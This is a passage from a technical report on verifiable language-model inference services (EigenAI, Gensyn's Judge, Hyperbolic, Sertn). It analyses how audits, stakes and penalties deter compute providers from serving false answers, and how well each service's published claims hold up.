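| Cheat half the time | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
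| Cheat at the most profitable constant rate | 9.4% | 13.6% | 6.2% |
| Cheat, then leave | 11.8% | 13.5% | 9.3% |
| Cheat through the withdrawal period | 10.3% | 14.0% | 6.7% |

Shang and colleagues report that the remedy reduces the gains from cheating by 31–54% relative to the weaker simple protocol. Compared with the simple protocol that takes 50%, the reduction is only 21–35% for the last three strategies, and cheating half the time becomes slightly more profitable. According to the theorem, the two strategies that cheat at a constant rate should be unprofitable, since δ is above the calculated threshold of 0.932. Shang and colleagues attribute the remaining gains to the low starting penalty of 10%, which they chose to stress-test the other parts of the remedy.

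Raising the starting penalty makes cheating less profitable. With a 20% starting penalty, cheating at the most profitable constant rate still gains 2.9%, while cheating and then leaving roughly breaks even. At 30%, neither strategy is profitable. But these simulations start with a 20% audit rate, 20 times the rate that Shang and colleagues assume for EigenAI, so they do not show how well a higher starting penalty would work when audits are rare.

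The theorem does not cover providers who vary their cheating, for example by behaving well until their suspicion score has fallen. Shang and colleagues write that no such strategy was profitable in their simulations, but their table shows gains of 4.6–9.3% for several. The basic model also assumes an honest checker whose audits are always right. To guard against collusion, Shang and colleagues suggest a group of checkers with at least one honest member, but they leave the checkers' incentives as an open problem.

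### Starting again under a new name

A provider with a bad record can also register under a new name. This does little harm to a system that relies only on top-ups, because the new identity has to post a full stake and faces the full penalty again. It is a bigger problem when deterrence depends on the provider's record or on the loss of future business.

Qazi's model includes such a record. A provider that fails a check goes on probation and earns less until it passes later checks, and one level of probation is enough. In one example, the stake can't exceed 10, but deterrence requires a penalty worth 20. Probation makes up the difference by cutting pay from about 24 to 13.5 per period. Leaving and re-entering must cost at least as much as the provider would gain by escaping probation. Qazi counts the new stake toward this cost, although a provider that stayed would have to top up its old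 stake anyway. The remaining costs are registration and the income lost while the old stake is locked up. Qazi also assumes that each machine can have only one identity, since a provider with two could switch between them.

Shang and colleagues instead start every newcomer with some suspicion, so that a provider can't get a clean record by changing names. Their formula for the minimum starting suspicion must be wrong, however, because it raises that minimum as the registration fee rises. A higher fee makes new identities less attractive, so newcomers should need less suspicion. The general approach is still sound. If newcomers started on the same terms as a provider on probation, providers would gain nothing by changing names. Honest newcomers would earn less, though, until they had passed enough checks.

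## How operating services combine these parts

Eigen Labs, Gensyn, Hyperbolic and Inference Labs have each built or announced a service that combines several of these methods. They have published far more about how their checks should work than about how often anyone uses them. No published report appears to describe a provider losing its stake over a false answer from a language model.

### EigenAI from request to verdict

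EigenAI, from Eigen Labs, sells answers from open language models, mainly to software agents that trade, settle bets or make payments. It uses optimistic verification with exact comparison. Alves and colleagues, who work at Eigen Labs, describe the following procedure:

1. The client signs a request that fixes the model, the GPU type, the software versions, the rule for choosing tokens and the random seed.
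2. The provider runs the model under these conditions and signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the answer.
3. The provider encrypts the request and the answer and posts them with the receipt on EigenDA, a storage network, so that the evidence stays available.
4. A challenge window opens. Anyone can ask for a light audit, in which a few randomly chosen checkers re-run the request. A mismatch has no penalty at this stage, but it gives grounds for a full challenge.
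5. In a full challenge, the protocol draws a committee at random, weighted by stake. Each member re-runs the request inside trusted hardware and votes on whether the answer matches byte for byte.
6. If at least two-thirds of the committee vote that it matches, the answer stands. Otherwise the provider loses stake, and the committee's majority answer replaces the disputed one.

The trusted hardware is meant to keep the text private. Several parties each hold a share of the decryption key, and they release their shares only to a chip that certifies it is running the approved program. The chip decrypts the request, re-runs it and erases the key. The provider, however, has to read a prompt to run a model on it, unless it also works inside trusted hardware, which the protocol makes optional. Alves and colleagues nonetheless list the provider among the parties that never see readable text.

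Encryption also limits who can usefully challenge a result. An outsider can check the signature and the hashes but can't tell whether an encrypted answer is wrong, so challenges will probably come from the client or follow a light audit.

### Detecting a fraud and punishing it

Since honest runs match exactly, one honest re-run can detect a false answer. Punishing the provider depends on the committee, and Alves and colleagues assume that honest parties hold at least two-thirds of the stake and that the trusted hardware works.

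The voting rule protects clients better than providers. A false answer survives only if colluders cast two-thirds of the votes, but just over a third of the votes can convict an honest provider. Suppose colluders hold 30% of the stake, which the assumption allows, and the committee has 15 members with equal votes. Colluders then have a 28% chance of getting the six seats they need to convict an honest provider, and a 0.4% chance of getting the ten they need to save a dishonest one. Taken literally, the rule also counts a missing vote as a vote against the provider.

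A larger committee would reduce this risk. Alves and colleagues say in one place that the committee should represent a supermajority of all stake, but then the holders of most of the stake would have to re-run every disputed request.

The payments also favour conviction. Committee members receive a share of the stake they take from a convicted provider, and the paper describes no payment for clearing an honest one. Colluders with a third of the votes could therefore make money by convicting honest providers. The last resort against them would be a fork, in which the people who stake money agree to continue with a version of the system that penalises the colluders.

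Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, argues that exposed signing keys can defeat an entire security model based on trusted hardware. An attacker with such keys could make an altered program look like the approved one and obtain the decryption key. Sacra cites the June 2026 exploit of the Taiko bridge, a system for moving assets between blockchains, as evidence.

Unlike many of the designs above, EigenAI's penalty formula includes everything a cheat could gain from a false answer. If that gain is G, the amount taken is F, and a successful challenge has probability π, cheating loses money on average when

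(1 − π)G < πF.

With a gain of $10,000 and a penalty of $1 million, the minimum π required is just under 1%. Alves and colleagues argue that light audits and clients' own challenges will make π high enough, but they do not estimate it. They also recommend EigenAI for decisions that trigger irreversible actions, although a penalty comes too late for a client who acts before the challenge window closes.

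### EigenAI's reproducibility tests

Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with H100 GPUs, for a total of 10,000 runs. They hashed the prompt, the logits and the tokens of each run, and all the hashes matched. They still matched when the number of GPUs changed or the machines were running other work. No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100, although the logits differed by only about 0.0000001.

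If the 10,000 runs were independent, they would rule out a mismatch rate above about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but they reused the same prompts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The researchers also varied the batch size by only 20%, while a busy commercial server may go from one request to dozens within seconds.

In a reported test with eight requests per batch, deterministic kernels made a complete run 1.8% slower, compared with roughly a third to a half for SGLang's batch-invariant mode in 2025. But according to EigenCloud's *EigenAI Overview*, the service handles each request alone, without batching. A GPU that works this way could produce several times fewer tokens than one that serves eight users together, and the 1.8% does not include this loss.

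### What EigenAI enforces

EigenCloud, Eigen Labs' cloud platform, launched EigenAI in September 2025 as a "mainnet alpha", an early version on the live network. In the launch announcement, EigenCloud advised against using it for production work. The Eigen Foundation had set aside tens of millions of EIGEN, the platform's currency, with a provider run by Eigen Labs itself, but the protocol could not take any of it as a penalty. EigenCloud promised to add such penalties, known as slashing, and a verification service in the general release, which it expected within months.

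Later descriptions of the service are harder to reconcile. EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here*, from January 2026, calls the service live and describes slashing in the present tense. But in April, the EigenAI documentation still listed third-party re-runs as a target for the general release and offered access only on request. In the same documentation, EigenCloud was still promising to publish the software that clients need to repeat a run, which it had said the previous September would follow within days. In July, Sacra described EigenCloud as still in alpha.

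EigenLayer, the underlying restaking platform, has been able to confiscate stakes since 17 April 2025, according to The Defiant's *EigenLayer Activates Mainnet Slashing on April 17*. But Blockdaemon, a staking infrastructure company, says that each service built on EigenLayer sets its own conditions for confiscation and that providers have to opt in. EigenAI launched five months after slashing became available and did not use it at first. Blockdaemon also mentions a 14-day wait for withdrawals, which would keep a stake open to confiscation during any shorter challenge window.

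So the public record does not establish that an EigenAI provider can lose money today. Eigen Labs ran the provider during the alpha phase, so a client's main protection was probably the company's reputation. QuickNode's *EigenCloud by EigenLayer* gives a total of more than 2 billion tokens served during that phase, but EigenCloud's announcements do not give the number of answers audited or challenged.

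Eigen Labs has since started a second inference network, which EigenCloud's *Project Darkbloom* describes as research into running models on idle Macs. According to Darkbloom, the network is in public alpha and sends encrypted requests to machines whose hardware it has verified. Its clients rely on Apple's chips instead of a committee that re-runs their requests.

### Gensyn's Judge and reproducible runtime

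Gensyn's Judge uses a language model to evaluate other models' answers. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a design in which several providers run the same evaluation and Verde's dispute game settles any disagreement, possibly with the client as referee. The design has no random audits because every evaluation runs at least twice.

Judge runs on Gensyn's reproducible runtime, which combines deterministic kernels with a compiler that translates a model into operations a GPU can run. The compiler may split or merge the model's operations, so it labels each resulting operation with its place in the original model. Without these labels, two providers might be unable to agree on which operation they were disputing.

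Gensyn first used Judge in a betting game. Models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem while the game revealed the evidence step by step, and early correct bets paid more than late ones. Judge then read all the evidence and decided which models had won. The announcement specifies no stake, penalty or deadline for disputes. Gensyn's later account of Verde in production reports no disputes.

Gensyn has since concentrated on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Its *Introducing Delphi*, published in December 2025, presented a market platform and listed Verde's checks as "coming soon". Delphi went live in April 2026, and Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, published that May, describes a "tiered AI judge" that settles its markets. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* reports that, according to Gensyn, the model's weights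 are fixed in advance and anyone can re-run its reasoning.

Prediction markets suit voluntary checks because anyone who loses a bet has a reason to re-run the decision. Checkers therefore don't need planted errors or attention tests to keep them interested. The stakes can be large compared with the cost of a re-run. During Delphi's test phase, one sports market attracted more than 87,000 traders and $4.88 million in bets, according to *Gensyn's Vision*, a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. But a trader who finds a mismatch needs a way to overturn the result, and Gensyn's description of Judge doesn't include one.

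Traders can repeat a run with the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), which Gensyn released in March 2026. Gensyn's *Introducing REE* explains that each run produces the generated text and a receipt that ties the text to the model, prompt and settings. Gensyn's instructions describe two ways to check a receipt. Validation only checks that its hashes are consistent, while verification reruns the whole computation.

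A receipt commits the provider to a claim, so that a later re-run can prove the claim wrong. Without verification, a receipt cannot expose a false answer, because a cheating provider can hash the false answer together with the correct prompt and model name and produce a receipt whose hashes all match. Gensyn's *Receipts* suggests instead that anyone can check whether a result is consistent with its inputs without re-running the computation.

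REE has also removed some limits of Gensyn's earlier library, RepOps, which worked only on a single GPU. According to Gensyn's release notes, an April 2026 update cut the overhead of reproducible runs to a third and allowed models of up to 72 billion weights. It does this by dividing the model into groups of layers, which doesn't change the rounding.

Gensyn says it has also applied its methods to training. It says it audited the machines that trained open-1b, which it calls the first model that people "don't have to trust," and that a larger model, open-8b, is in training. No outside group appears to have published a repeat of the audit.

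Traders may also dispute whether a verdict is true, which re-running the computation cannot settle. Gensyn now studies this problem too. A July 2026 paper listed on Gensyn's *machines that predict the future* proposes combining a neutral AI report with a vote, so that overturning a result can require a larger majority.

### Hyperbolic's trusted validators

Hyperbolic uses its Proof of Sampling protocol in a marketplace for other people's GPUs. By September 2025, the system it described differed from the published protocol in two ways.

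First, the auditors are "trusted validator nodes" instead of randomly chosen members of the network. If a validator gets a different result from the provider, it reports this to Hyperbolic's central software, which starts an arbitration process. Using trusted validators makes collusion between providers and auditors much less likely, and validators that the company pays or runs itself don't depend on catching cheats for their income. However, the client has to trust Hyperbolic, which chooses the validators.

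Second, services audit new providers more often than those with a good record or a larger stake. This saves work, but a provider could behave well until audits become rare and then start cheating, unless the penalty rises as the audit rate falls.

Hyperbolic illustrates the principle with a train ticket that costs $10, a $100 fine and inspectors who check one passenger in ten. With these numbers, riding without a ticket costs the same on average as buying one, so the fine would have to be slightly higher to make buying a ticket cheaper.

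Hyperbolic reported more than a billion tokens a day and over 40,000 developers, but not its audit rate, the size of its penalties or the number of cheats it had caught. In the only relevant outside measurement, by Karvonen and colleagues, Hyperbolic's output differed more from the reference than Groq's did, possibly because of software or settings. Clients therefore can't assume that the output of a service with random audits will match that of a standard installation of the model.

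### Sertn's deferred proofs

Inference Labs' Sertn replaces the re-run with a cryptographic proof. The provider answers immediately and has to prove the answer later only if the protocol selects it. Shang and colleagues give a 0.5% audit rate and a 10% penalty for Sertn. At those rates, a provider must stake at least 2,000 times what it saves by cheating once to meet the one-round condition.

Deferring proofs greatly reduces the computation they require. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a response. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. If Sertn's proofs had a similar overhead, proving 0.5% of answers would add 35–48% to the average computation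 per answer. Re-running the same share would add only 0.5%, but a proof requires neither an honest committee nor a second machine with the same GPU.

Rounding can still cause problems when a protocol uses proofs. If the proof covers a whole-number version of the model but the provider answered with ordinary floating-point software, the protocol must tolerate rounding differences between the two, as IMMACULATE does.

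It is unclear how much Sertn has been used. Shang and colleagues class it as deployed, but they also class EigenAI as deployed, even though the protocol could not confiscate stake in EigenAI's alpha version. Their figures for Sertn describe its rules, not actual audits.

### The record so far

The lack of reported slashings is weak evidence that providers are honest. It could also mean that few people check, that companies settle problems privately, or that penalties are not yet in force. Audit results would be more informative. If a service published the results of 3,000 random audits with reliable checks and no failures, clients could be 95% confident that providers were cheating on fewer than about 0.1% of requests. EigenCloud, Gensyn and Hyperbolic do not give such figures in their descriptions of these checks.

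| | EigenAI | Gensyn's Judge | Hyperbolic | Sertn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest known status | Alpha in July 2026 | Described as deployed; related market platform live since April 2026 | Described as in use in 2025 | Described as deployed in 2026; level of use unclear |
| What is compared | Exact bytes of the answer | Results, then single operators | Provider's output and a re-run | Answer and a later proof |
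| Who checks | Anyone may challenge, but the text is encrypted | A second provider | Trusted validators | Protocol demands a proof at random |
| Audit rate | Not yet fixed | Every evaluation runs at least twice | Depends on record and stake | 0.5% |
| Who decides | Committee vote inside trusted hardware | Referee re-runs one operator | Arbitration started by central software | Check of the proof |
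| Penalty | Loss of stake, not enforced at launch | None specified | Amount not stated | 10% of stake |
| Reproducibility assumption | Same GPU type and software | Gensyn's runtime gives identical results on supported hardware | Honest re-runs agree | Proved computation matches the delivered answer |
| Company statements about operation | 10,000 matching test runs | Used to decide a betting game | Over a billion tokens a day | No audit results found |
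| Outside measurement | None found | None found | Unexplained differences in one model's output | None found |
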